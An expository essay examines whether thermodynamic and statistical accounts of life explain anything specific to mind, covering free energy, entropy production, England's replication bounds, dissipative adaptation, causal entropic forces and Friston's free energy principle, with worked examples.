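# Do thermodynamic descriptions of living systems explain anything specific to mind?

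## Two meanings of free energy, and the question about mind

Thermodynamics is the branch of physics that deals with heat, work and the direction of natural processes. Nineteenth-century physicists developed it with steam engines in mind, but it also applies to organisms, because energy flows through every living thing. An animal takes in food and oxygen, uses them to build tissue, move and keep its nerves firing, and gives off heat and waste. If the flow stops, the animal dies and its body gradually approaches the temperature and chemistry of its surroundings.

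Some scientists have extended this description from the body to the mind. In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger linked the way organisms hold off decay to learning and consciousness. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) surveys successors who tied memory, emotion or decision-making to flows of energy. The best-known current proposal is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising "variational free energy". Critics mainly object that a description that also fits flames, stones and thermostats cannot explain what is special about minds. Defenders consider it an achievement to describe every level of life in one vocabulary.

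Part of the disagreement comes from the term "free energy", which names both a physical quantity and a statistical one. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge both sides.

### Energy that can do work

Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight or pushing ions across a membrane. Physicists measure it in joules. It is only a part because work needs energy in an organised form. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, give the example of a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, their motion can drive a turbine, but if the same energy takes the form of random jostling, no machine can turn all of it into work. For a system at constant temperature and volume the usable part is the Helmholtz free energy:

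A = U − TS

Here U is the internal energy, T is the temperature, and S is the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of the parts match what an observer sees from outside. The more arrangements there are, the less of the energy is available to do work.

A one-kilogram stone at the top of a ten-metre slope has about 98 joules of free energy relative to the bottom. With a rope and a pulley, it could raise another weight on its way down. If it simply rolls, friction and the final impact turn the 98 joules into heat, and the stone comes to rest. The total energy is unchanged, but the free energy is gone, and the stone has no means of replacing it.

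A candle flame keeps its shape for hours while the matter in it changes from moment to moment. Wax and oxygen together hold free energy in their chemical bonds, which the flame releases as heat and light. The heat melts and vaporises more wax and draws in fresh air, which keeps the flame burning. Scientists call this kind of ordered pattern, which lasts only while energy flows through it, a "dissipative structure".

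A living cell also burns fuel, but in small steps, and it captures part of the free energy in a carrier molecule, adenosine triphosphate (ATP). Splitting one ATP molecule inside a cell releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about twenty times the typical energy of thermal jostling at body temperature. Enzymes couple this reaction to tasks that would not otherwise run. In a nerve cell, splitting one ATP molecule powers a pump that moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, both against the direction in which they would drift. The resulting imbalance stores free energy that the neuron uses when it fires. Like the flame, the cell needs a constant supply of free energy, but it uses part of that supply to make the pumps and enzymes that capture the next portion.

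### Steady without being at rest

Each of these processes generates entropy, at a rate physicists call entropy production. The rate is zero only for a process that runs equally well forward and backward in time. A film of the stone rolling downhill looks absurd in reverse, and one of the flame nearly as odd.

Yet the flame also looks the same from one minute to the next. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, use a cup of coffee and cream to explain how both can be true. Left alone, the cream spreads until the mixture is uniform, and the cup reaches an equilibrium steady state. If somebody keeps stirring in one direction, the proportions still do not change, but the liquid circulates, and only while the stirring continues. The stirred cup is in a nonequilibrium steady state, in which its statistics stay constant while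 energy keeps flowing through it.

The formal difference between the two cups is detailed balance, the condition that every transition between two states happens as often as its reverse. Suppose a molecule hops among three shapes, A, B and C, and spends a third of its time in each. Detailed balance holds if each hop is equally likely to go forward (A to B to C and back to A) or backward. If each hop goes forward with probability 0.8 and backward with probability 0.2, the molecule still spends a third of its time in each shape, so counting shapes would not reveal the change. But hops from A to B now outnumber hops from B to A by four to one. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for measuring this imbalance. It multiplies the frequency of each hop by the logarithm of the ratio between that frequency and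 the frequency of the reverse hop, then adds the results over every ordered pair of states. The total is zero for the balanced molecule and 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms) per hop, for the biased one.

Entropy production, like free energy, has a physical and a statistical meaning. In a real molecule it has a physical basis, because something like ATP must supply the energy that biases the molecule towards one direction. But the formula needs only frequencies, so anyone can apply it to a series of data. Millidge and colleagues warn that "energy" is a metaphor in their stirring example, since the mathematics covers random processes that need not conserve energy. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues make a similar point about recordings of whole brain regions. These recordings look different when played forwards and backwards, but at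 that scale the difference does not correspond to heat given off or fuel consumed.

### Free energy as a score for beliefs

Variational free energy comes from statistics, where it helps people infer hidden causes from observations. For example, suppose a rabbit hears a rustle. The hidden state s is either a fox or the wind, and each has a probability of 0.5 before the rustle. A fox would produce the rustle with probability 0.8, and the wind would produce it with probability 0.2. These numbers make up a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations.

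The probability of hearing the rustle is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The surprisal of the observation is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 nats, so less probable observations have higher surprisal. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after the rustle. The fox accounts for 0.4 of the total 0.5, so its probability is now 0.8, and the wind's is 0.2.

Let q(s) stand for whatever belief the rabbit actually holds. Its variational free energy is

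F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s,o)]

where o is the observation, p(s,o) is the model's joint probability for cause and observation, and E_q means an average weighted by the belief q. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, shows that the same quantity splits into two parts:

F = divergence of q(s) from the correct belief p(s|o) + surprisal

The divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. F is therefore never smaller than the surprisal, and equals it when the belief is exactly right.

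| Belief (fox, wind) | Divergence | Surprisal | F, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| (1, 0) | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A rabbit that ignores the rustle and a rabbit that becomes certain of a fox make errors of exactly the same size. A rabbit can lower F to 0.693 by changing its belief, but no further. To go lower, it would have to change what it hears, for instance by moving, or change its model. In active inference, the family of models that applies these ideas to behaviour, agents reduce free energy by acting as well as by perceiving.

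With two hidden states, F is unnecessary because Bayes' rule takes one line. With millions of combinations of causes, the sum that gives the probability of the observation becomes infeasible to compute, but F requires only the model and a trial belief. A program, or perhaps a brain, can adjust the belief step by step until F stops falling. Gottwald and Braun compare saying that a distribution minimises variational free energy to saying that a number minimises the squared error from some target. F is a measure of error, and statisticians could design many others with the same minimum.

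### What the two quantities share

The two quantities share a name because their formulas have the same form. F also equals an average "energy", E_q[−ln p(s,o)], minus the entropy of the belief. For the rabbit that ignores the rustle, this is 1.609 − 0.693 = 0.916. The Helmholtz formula is U − TS, and Gottwald and Braun write both as an energy plus or minus a constant times an entropy, where the constant converts units of entropy into units of energy. Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the physical quantity and also proposed that perception relies on internal models of the world, but he never connected the two. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues did so in the 1990s, in a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine.

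Boltzmann's constant can be used to convert nats to joules only if the probabilities describe the physical states of the system whose energy is at issue. The rabbit's probabilities describe foxes and wind, so its improvement of 0.223 nats can't be converted this way. If it could, at about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat at body temperature, the improvement would equal about a hundredth of the energy one ATP molecule releases. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013) draw the same distinction in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*. Variational free energy depends on a distribution over hidden states that the brain's internal states encode, whereas Helmholtz free energy depends on the distribution over the physical internal states themselves. Kenny reports that Friston's early writings on the free energy principle often conflated the two and confused many readers.

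The two free energies coincide in one special case. Kenny imagines a population of neurons whose generative model is the same function as its physical energy, measured in units of the thermal scale. When the senses hold some of the neurons in a fixed state, the population's extra thermodynamic free energy, relative to equilibrium, equals the variational free energy of the belief it encodes, and the second law would push both down. Kenny labels this part of the paper speculative, and active inference can be used without it. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) relates the two quantities more broadly, tracing both to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, a rule for choosing the least committed distribution that fits the known facts. That is a good reason for their common form, but it does not give the rabbit's 0.916 nats a value in joules.

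So lowering one free energy does not by itself lower the other. The closest link between them is a lemma by Sengupta and colleagues, which covers only part of F. They divide F into complexity, the divergence of the new belief from the prior belief, and inaccuracy, the average surprisal of the observation given each cause. They argue that a brain deprived of input for long enough settles into the state that encodes its prior beliefs, where complexity and Helmholtz free energy are both at their minimum. The physical theorem behind this concerns a closed system at equilibrium, and a living brain is not one, since its blood supply is constant. Even if the lemma holds, F can fall while complexity, the part tied to Helmholtz free energy, rises. In the rabbit example, as the belief moves from (0.5, 0.5) to the correct (0.8, 0.2), inaccuracy falls from 0.916 to 0.500 while complexity rises from zero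 to 0.193.

Behaviour can further separate the two kinds of free energy. A rabbit that bolts to find out whether there is a fox burns ATP to improve its belief. In *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024) treat such cases as a trade-off that every organism has to manage. They object that models which treat food merely as a preferred observation cannot easily distinguish searching for fuel from other kinds of problem solving.

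A system can have a definite variational free energy but no definite absolute rate of entropy production. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots, which grow and divide rather like cells. After choosing a generative model, Pearson could calculate a variational free energy for each spot with ordinary statistics. The absolute rate of entropy production had no definite value because the model's key reaction runs only forwards, which makes the formula give infinity.

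### Cognition, and three questions about a description

As a working definition, cognition covers sensing, memory, learning and planning, but its boundary is disputed. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* compares the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds ago and changes course if it has fallen. Some biologists count this as cognition because it involves sensing and a brief memory, while others reserve the word for animals with nervous systems. The boundary can also fall within an organism. Fields and colleagues point out that modellers often attribute computation to some components, such as an animal's brain, and treat the rest, such as its gut, as infrastructure, and that this choice reflects what interests the modeller. Consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, is a separate matter, and a theory could explain planning without explaining experience.

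People can easily confuse three questions about a physical or statistical description of minds: whether it is true of minds, whether it distinguishes them from things without minds, and whether it explains how they work. The answers can differ. "Featherless biped" is true of human beings and nearly distinguishes them from everything else, but explains nothing about them. The sodium pump helps explain how brains work, but it isn't specific to them, since kidney cells use the same pump. Every known mind needs a steady supply of free energy, as does a candle flame.

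Variational free energy (F) raises the same difficulty, though less obviously. When Pearson followed the chemical spots through 689 divisions, F rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, the kind of life-cycle pattern one might hope to find in an organism. But the equations that govern the chemicals do not include the quantities from which Pearson computed F, and the calculation would have been the same whether or not the spots inferred anything. Such a pattern in F is therefore weak evidence that a system holds beliefs, let alone that it has a mind.

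A shared description also does not guarantee a shared mechanism. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, compared two networks of three on-off units, in which each unit copies one unit with 75 per cent reliability. In one network the copying runs in a single loop through all three units. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all three units are on, any given next state has the same probability in both networks, so they have the same expected free energy, the forward-looking relative of F that active inference uses to choose actions. Yet a disturbance to one unit can reach every unit in the first network but not in the second. Tanabe's result concerns a single starting state and a single step ahead, and an experimenter could tell the networks apart by starting them from other states.

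## Life and mind as ways of dissipating energy

A living body stays ordered, although the second law of thermodynamics holds that total entropy never falls. In 1944 Schrödinger explained that the law applies to the organism and its surroundings together, so an organism can keep its own entropy low if it raises the entropy outside by at least as much. On this account the second law permits life. Several later scientists made the bolder claim that the law favours life, and eventually mind, because organisms use up free energy faster than lifeless matter does.

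### Convection, perception and memory

In the 1960s the physical chemist Ilya Prigogine worked on the theory of dissipative structures, which showed that a flow of energy can create order as well as destroy it. The textbook case is a thin layer of oil heated from below. While the temperature difference is small, heat passes upward from molecule to molecule and the oil stays still. Above a threshold the oil begins to circulate in regular cells, which carry heat faster than conduction alone and so dissipate energy faster.

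Rod Swenson and the psychologist Michael Turvey built a theory of behaviour on this observation in 1991. Their theory relies on Swenson's law of maximum entropy production, which holds that a system takes whichever available paths even out differences in energy fastest. Swenson's example is a heated cabin in the snow. Heat leaks slowly through the walls, but if somebody opens a window, most of it leaves that way. If ordered flow is faster than disordered flow, order should arise wherever it can. Perception and action add new paths. An animal that smells food can walk to it and burn it, whereas a stone can lose energy only to things it touches.

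Moralez and Favela (2016), in *Thermodynamics and Cognition*, report Swenson and Turvey's historical evidence. The earliest organisms lived without oxygen. Then some bacteria began to use sunlight to split water, releasing oxygen into the atmosphere, and later organisms used that oxygen to burn organic matter. At each stage living things became more ordered and the biosphere produced entropy faster.

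Moralez and Favela extend the argument to memory. A system without memory uses up free energy only when it happens to meet some. An animal with memory can pass up a small meal now for a larger one later, and they suggest that education and financial planning work the same way. They compare learning to a river that deepens its own channel, so that the next rain is more likely to follow the same course. In the brain, connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger, which makes the same response more likely next time.

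Moralez and Favela's account of memory is hard to reconcile with the law it relies on. If a system always takes the fastest path to dissipating energy, an animal that waits for a better meal is an exception, unless dissipation is measured over a longer period. But if theorists can choose the period afterwards, they can make almost anything the animal does appear to maximize dissipation. Moralez and Favela describe memory as a physical feedback that lets the past influence the present, a description that also fits a river channel. They also treat their law as the same as Friston's free energy principle, although that principle concerns variational free energy, not entropy production.

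### Annila's argument that cognition needs no theory of its own

The physicist Arto Annila goes further than any of these authors. In *On the Origin of Cognition* (2024), he starts from the premise that a good explanation uses terms better understood than the thing it explains, so a theory that accounted for cognition in cognitive terms would fail from the start. He looks instead for a principle that covers everything, and proposes that energy always flows so as to even out differences in the least time. He treats natural selection as one instance, since a species spreads by using up free energy faster than its rivals. He treats vision as another, in which light triggers changes in the eye's receptor cells and signals spread from there through the nervous system, much as rain gathers into streams and fans out in a delta.

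Annila's evidence is mostly statistical. Response times, recall and forgetting follow skewed distributions close to power laws, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. Many quantities outside psychology do too, and Annila compares electrical activity in the cortex to earthquakes. Since the data do not distinguish thinking from other processes, Annila concludes that "cognition requires no explanation of its own". The view also offers explanations for particular mental habits. On this view, for example, people cling to first impressions because rebuilding everything that rests on them takes free energy.

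This is the most consistent version of the dissipative view and makes the fewest exceptions for minds, but its support is weak. Many unrelated mechanisms, including the multiplication of random factors, produce skewed distributions, so finding the same curve in different systems does not show that they have a common cause. The principle is also hard to refute. Annila holds that when a process looks less than optimal, the observer must have overlooked some force, and that the governing equation cannot be solved to predict a particular course. Annila does say that finding a substance not made of photons would refute the theory, but standard particle physics already treats electrons and quarks as elementary particles, which are not made of photons.

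### England's inequality for self-replication

Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought more exact mathematics to the subject. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from a general relation between heat and irreversibility. Let I and II be any two conditions that an observer can tell apart. Then

entropy production from I to II ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)]

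where P is the probability of each transition in a given time. The more a process outpaces its own reversal, the more entropy it must produce. Now let I be a situation with one replicator, meaning anything that copies itself, and II a situation with two. In a short time dt the replicator makes a copy with probability g·dt, and the new copy turns back into its ingredients with probability δ·dt. The time cancels, which leaves

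βΔq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δq is the average heat released per copy. The factor β is 1/kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, and it converts heat into a pure number. Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the food and waste around the replicator. The left side is the total entropy production per copy. On the right, g is the rate of copying and δ is the rate of reversal, so 1/δ measures durability. If copying happens a thousand times as often as reversal, the minimum is ln 1000, or about 6.9. At body temperature that is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, less than half of what one ATP molecule releases.

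England concluded that, of two replicators with equal durability and equal Δs, the one that releases more heat can in principle grow faster. He also concluded that, other things equal, a more durable replicator must release more heat to grow at the same speed. His example is an RNA molecule that copies itself once an hour and takes about four years to break down in water. By the inequality, copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts for tens of millions of years, so the same reaction would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than it can.

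For the bacterium *E. coli*, England had to estimate how often a newly formed cell turns back into the food that went into it. Nobody has seen this happen, but it must be rarer than water breaking every protein bond in the cell within one division time. A bacterium has about 1.6 billion such bonds, each of which would last some 600 years, and it divides in 20 minutes. The resulting minimum is about 42 kT of heat per bond. The measured figure is 220 kT, so the bacterium releases less than six times the minimum. The estimate depends on modelling choices. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England 2012), an earlier version of the work, gave a minimum of about 75 kT, which put the bacterium within a factor of three.

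The general relation remains well supported. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived it from deterministic physics and found another version that also holds for quantum systems. Its application to growth and death is more doubtful. Using the same theoretical framework as England, Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that g and δ cannot both be constant rates per replicator. If existing copies make it much easier for new ones to form, they must make the reverse reaction easier to the same degree. Reversal then speeds up as the population grows, so δ is no longer a fixed property of each replicator.

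Real replicators avoid this problem because they decay into something other than their ingredients. RNA breaks down by reacting with water, which is not the reverse of the copying reaction. The true reversal depends on the concentration of a by-product called pyrophosphate, and experimenters have seen it run as fast as a minute per RNA unit, compared with about four years for breakdown in water. Bacteria die at a rate of about five in ten thousand per generation. Putting that rate in the formula gives a minimum heat of 7.6 kT for making a bacterium, well below the roughly 20 kT that one ATP molecule provides. Kolchinsky concludes that copying and ordinary decay are independent processes, so no universal law ties heat to both. England's calculation still sets a floor for the complete reversal of a cell division, but that floor barely constrains the growth of actual populations.

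### Dissipative adaptation

England's better-known idea does not require replication. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (Valente, Brito and Werlang, 2021) summarises it as the tendency of a driven, fluctuating system to end up in states it reached by absorbing an exceptional amount of work and then releasing it as heat. Similarly, if a strong shake of a tray of dips and ridges throws a ball over a high ridge, and friction takes up the energy on the far side, the ball is unlikely to return.

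The mathematics compares two possible destinations, B and C, for a system that starts in A:

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = e^(−(E_B − E_C)/kT) × [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × [⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ on the way to C / ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ on the way to B]

The first factor favours the state with lower energy E, as in ordinary equilibrium physics. The second compares how easily the system gets back to A from each state under the time-reversed drive. The third contains W, the work the system absorbs on the way, and the angle brackets mean an average over routes. This factor favours B if the system absorbs more work on the routes to B. The system has to absorb that work reliably, because a few routes on which it absorbs little dominate this kind of average.

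No law fixes the second factor, and it can outweigh the third. Suppose B and C have equal energy and every route to B absorbs 5 kT more work than every route to C. The third factor then favours B by about 148 to 1. But if returning from B is a thousand times less likely than returning from C, the system still ends up in C about seven times as often as in B. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) therefore present the general case in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* as a plausibility argument. They suggest that a system with very many parts will always have some directions of change in which absorbed work drives a drift that is hard to undo.

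Two simulations supported the idea. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles that form and break bonds while an outside force pushes them back and forth at a fixed frequency. The particles formed structures that resonate at that frequency, and the extra work these structures absorbed helped to stabilise them. Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals with randomly chosen reactions. Energy sources boosted some of the reactions, but the boost was strong only at rare combinations of concentrations. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017), the mixtures reached states of extreme forcing, in the 99th percentile of all possible outcomes, four times as often as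 expected.

In the same simulations, many of the chemical mixtures settled into equilibrium instead of showing the effect. The physicist Michael Lässig told Quanta Magazine that the study was pioneering, but that its results, from a small system with one set of rules, might not generalise. England was also cautious, and denied that the results showed where life came from.

Other work found the opposite tendency. Hridesh Kedia, England and colleagues, in *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs* (2019), simulated networks of springs, each with two stable lengths, under a repeated outside force. The networks settled into arrangements finely matched to the force that absorbed unusually little work from it. This can happen for the same reason that a ball on the shaken tray keeps leaving the places where the shaking moves it strongly and stays where the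 shaking barely moves it. A system can absorb a lot of work on the way to a state and very little once it is there. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) covers both tendencies in the quantum case, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) continues the study of such systems. Dissipative adaptation can therefore match a system to its environment, but the resulting state does not necessarily dissipate a lot.

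### Beads in oil

Laboratory experiments show how far lifeless structures can resemble organisms. In *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system* (2015), Dilip Kondepudi, Bruce Kay and James Dixon put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil with a grounded electrode, and hung a high-voltage electrode above it. Charge collects on the oil and pulls the beads into branching chains, which conduct it to ground. The chains sway, rejoin after a break and shift towards places where they collect more charge. As they grow, the current and entropy production tend to rise.

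De Bari, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024) review such work in *Bio-analog dissipative structures and principles of biological behavior* and conclude that non-living structures display end-directedness, self-maintenance and adaptability analogous to those of organisms. They propose that biologists think of organisms as sophisticated dissipative structures instead of comparing them to machines. A machine keeps its shape when switched off, whereas a chain of beads, like an organism, depends on the flow through it.

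The experiments show that movement towards a source of energy, and repair after damage, require neither a nervous system nor natural selection. It is less clear that they reveal the beginnings of a mind. Electrical attraction explains the beads' movement, and the chains need no record of where they found charge before. A sceptic could equally conclude from the experiments that movement towards energy is a poor test of cognition.

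### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer tried to derive intelligent behaviour from entropy directly, in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). The entropy in their proposal belongs to the possible futures of a system, and a hypothetical force pushes the system towards positions from which more futures are open:

F = T ∇S

S is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow from its present position up to a chosen time horizon. ∇S is the direction and steepness of the increase in S, and T sets the strength of the force. T is called "temperature", but it is a free parameter that no thermometer could measure.

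For example, suppose a particle moves at random among five cells in a row, one cell per step, and the horizon is two steps. If it starts in an end cell, it has one possible first step and two possible second steps, so the entropy of its paths is ln 2, or 0.69. If it starts in the cell next to an end cell, the entropy is 1.04. If it starts in the middle cell, it has four equally likely paths, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle.

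In one simulation, Wissner-Gross and Freer applied such a force to a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced, a position from which it can easily reach many others. In a second simulation, modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a large disc could not fit into a narrow tube that held another disc. The force led the large disc to use a third, smaller disc to free the one in the tube. The programmers did not specify a goal in either simulation. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that they had found a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour.

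The main objection is that the force depends on a calculation that real carts and poles can't perform. Before each push, the program uses the exact equations of the cart and pole to sample many of the cart's possible futures. No known physical interaction makes an object respond to the number of its possible futures. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made this point in *The New Yorker* in 2013, noting that inanimate objects do not behave as the theory describes. An animal might do something similar, but only if it had a model of its world and a way to search it. A theory of mind has to explain, in large part, how an animal acquires and uses such a model, whereas the simulation has the model built in.

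Bert Kappen, a physicist who works on control theory, raised a mathematical problem in a comment on the paper. If time is divided into steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the randomness added at each step. If that amount is the same at every position, so is the path entropy, and the force is zero. The corridor yields a force only because the walls reduce the randomness near them. The behaviour therefore depends on how the modeller represents noise and boundaries, not on a general property of physical systems.

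Later researchers kept the idea of open futures but dropped the claim that it is a force of nature. Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), describe agents that choose actions to maximise the entropy of their future actions and states. Death ends all paths, so the agents avoid it and look for food although they get no reward for eating. The simulated agents explored widely, played a form of hide-and-seek with a pursuer and, when balancing a pole on a cart, moved in ways the researchers call dancing. This is a substantive theory of motivation because, unlike theories based on reward, it predicts that a well-fed animal will keep varying what it does. It does not depend on dissipation, because path entropy is computed from probabilities, and two agents with the same path entropy could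 release very different amounts of heat.

### Whether driven systems maximise dissipation

The strong case depends on a law that driven systems tend towards greater dissipation. The second law is not such a law, because it gives the direction of a process but not its speed. A log in a dry shed keeps its free energy for decades, although burning would release it within an hour.

A simple electric circuit shows why maximum entropy production can seem right and still fail as a general law. Connect a 1-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor side by side to a 2-volt battery. They carry 2 amperes and 1 ampere and release 4 watts and 2 watts of heat, for a total of 6. Removing the second resistor would lower the total to 4 watts, so adding a path increases dissipation, as in Swenson's cabin. But suppose a source instead holds the total current at 3 amperes. The current divides as before and releases 6 watts,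 while an even division would release 6.75 watts and sending everything through the first resistor would release 9. Of all possible divisions, the actual one releases the least heat. Prigogine proved a related theorem, that systems close to equilibrium settle into the steady state with the lowest entropy production their constraints allow.

The evidence that systems far from equilibrium maximise dissipation is mixed. In 1975 the climate scientist Garth Paltridge divided the Earth into bands of latitude and assumed that winds and oceans move heat between them so as to maximise entropy production. The resulting temperatures were close to the real ones. In 2003 Roderick Dewar offered a general derivation of the principle from information theory, but Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker found errors in it in 2007. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical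 Reaction Networks* describes an opposite pressure, towards structures that need less work to maintain, and suggests that early biochemistry may have experienced the same pressure. Maximum dissipation is thus a useful assumption for some systems, but researchers have to check it case by case.

### A mind and a flame

A popular form of the claim, found in Scientific American's account of England's work, is that living things are much better than lifeless matter at capturing energy and dissipating it as heat. The comparison depends on which lifeless matter one chooses. The Moon turns nearly nine tenths of the sunlight that reaches it into heat and the Earth only about seven tenths, although clouds and ice explain much of the difference. A candle that burns six grams of wax an hour gives off around 75 watts. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy by Annila's figures, which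 comes to roughly 20 watts for a person at rest. The amount of dissipation therefore does not distinguish a mind from a flame. Whether changes in dissipation within one brain follow changes in thought is a separate, empirical question.

A defender can reply that what matters is how an organism dissipates energy. The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that physics like England's may be necessary to explain life but is not sufficient. She finds Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a dissipative structure that has lasted for centuries, quite different from living things because it does not respond to information about its surroundings. The systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena also pointed to inheritance, since organisms pass on traits that affect how fast their descendants reproduce. Eugene Shakhnovich, England's undergraduate supervisor, dismissed any link between the simulations and biology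 as speculation.

Moralez and Favela in effect concede Walker's point when they use memory to distinguish animals from rivers. A moth following a scent trail shows how much this changes the explanation. The scent carries almost no energy, and the moth would burn about as much fuel if it flew the other way. An observer can tell from its rate of dissipation that it is flying, but to explain why it turns left, the observer needs to know what its antennae detected and how its nervous system used that signal.

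## The free energy principle as one description of everything that persists

Friston's free energy principle starts from the relation between the inside of a system and its surroundings, which a rate of dissipation does not describe. Friston first proposed it as a theory of the cortex, then extended it to the whole brain. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), a monograph, presents it as a general physics of things with boundaries.

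Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) set out the derivation in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They ask what things must do if they exist, whereas biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist.

### Random motion and a steady state

The derivation begins with a Langevin equation, which physicists use for anything that moves partly at random:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

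Here x is a list of all the quantities that describe a system and its surroundings, such as temperatures, positions and concentrations. The flow f(x) is the average rate at which those quantities change from their present values, and ω stands for random fluctuations of strength Γ. Friston and colleagues start from this equation because physicists can derive quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from it.

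Next they assume a steady state, in which the probability p(x) of any set of values stays the same. They reason that something that lasts must keep returning to a characteristic range of states. A healthy person's temperature, for example, varies but stays within a degree or so of 37 °C. Each state then has a surprisal, I(x) = −ln p(x), which is low for 37 °C and very high for 45 °C. The assumption can hold only for a limited period, since people grow, age and die.

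The steady state restricts the flow. Fluctuations constantly scatter the system, so the flow must gather it back at a matching rate or p(x) would spread out. The flow therefore has two parts:

f(x) = −Γ∇I(x) + Q∇I(x)

The gradient ∇I points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest, so the Γ term moves the system towards more probable states. The Q term moves it at right angles to the gradient, so it circulates among equally probable states, as a walker can go round a hill without climbing it. (A further correction term vanishes when Γ and Q are the same everywhere.) This circulation breaks detailed balance and distinguishes the stirred cup of coffee from the settled one.

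A state's surprisal depends on how often the system visits it, so saying that a system "descends surprisal" means that it tends to return to the states it usually occupies, which is not yet a hypothesis about organisms.

### A boundary and a belief

The theory needs a boundary to describe one thing rather than the whole world. Friston and colleagues sort the quantities in x into four groups by which ones can directly change which others. They use a single cell as an example.

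| States | What can change them directly | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | External, sensory and active states | The surroundings |
| Sensory (s) | External, sensory and active states | The cell surface |
| Active (a) | Sensory, active and internal states | Protein filaments beneath the surface |
| Internal (μ) | Sensory, active and internal states | The interior |

The outside and the inside never affect each other directly. The sensory and active states between them make up the Markov blanket, written b, and the blanket and internal states together make up what Friston calls a particle, whatever its size. The blanket condition is

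p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

Anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by inspecting the inside. Friston and colleagues derive this condition from the absence of direct influences between inside and outside, given some restrictions on how the flow circulates. They also give a version for whole paths through time, which needs no steady state. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, calls this version the proper definition of a boundary.

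The next step connects the principle with mind. Each state of the blanket determines a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If each most likely internal state goes with only one such distribution, a function can map these internal states to the distributions. The distribution is then called a "belief", q(η), which the internal state encodes.

Such a dictionary does not always exist. Da Costa notes that many different images on the retina can produce the same activity in the visual cortex, and the dictionary fails if those images correspond to different scenes. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), by Da Costa, Friston, Heins and Pavliotis, gives a condition for the dictionary to exist, then assumes that the condition holds. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2023), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues note that "belief" here means only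 a probability distribution, not something a person could assert or deny.

The last step brings in variational free energy:

F = divergence of q(η) from p(η | b) + surprisal of the particle's own states

This is the same quantity as the rabbit's score in the earlier example, with the blanket and internal states in place of the rustle. At the most likely internal state, the belief is correct by construction, so the divergence is zero and F equals the surprisal. Apart from its circulating part, the flow of internal and active states descends surprisal, so we can equally say it descends F. Changes in internal states then look like perception, and changes in active states like action.

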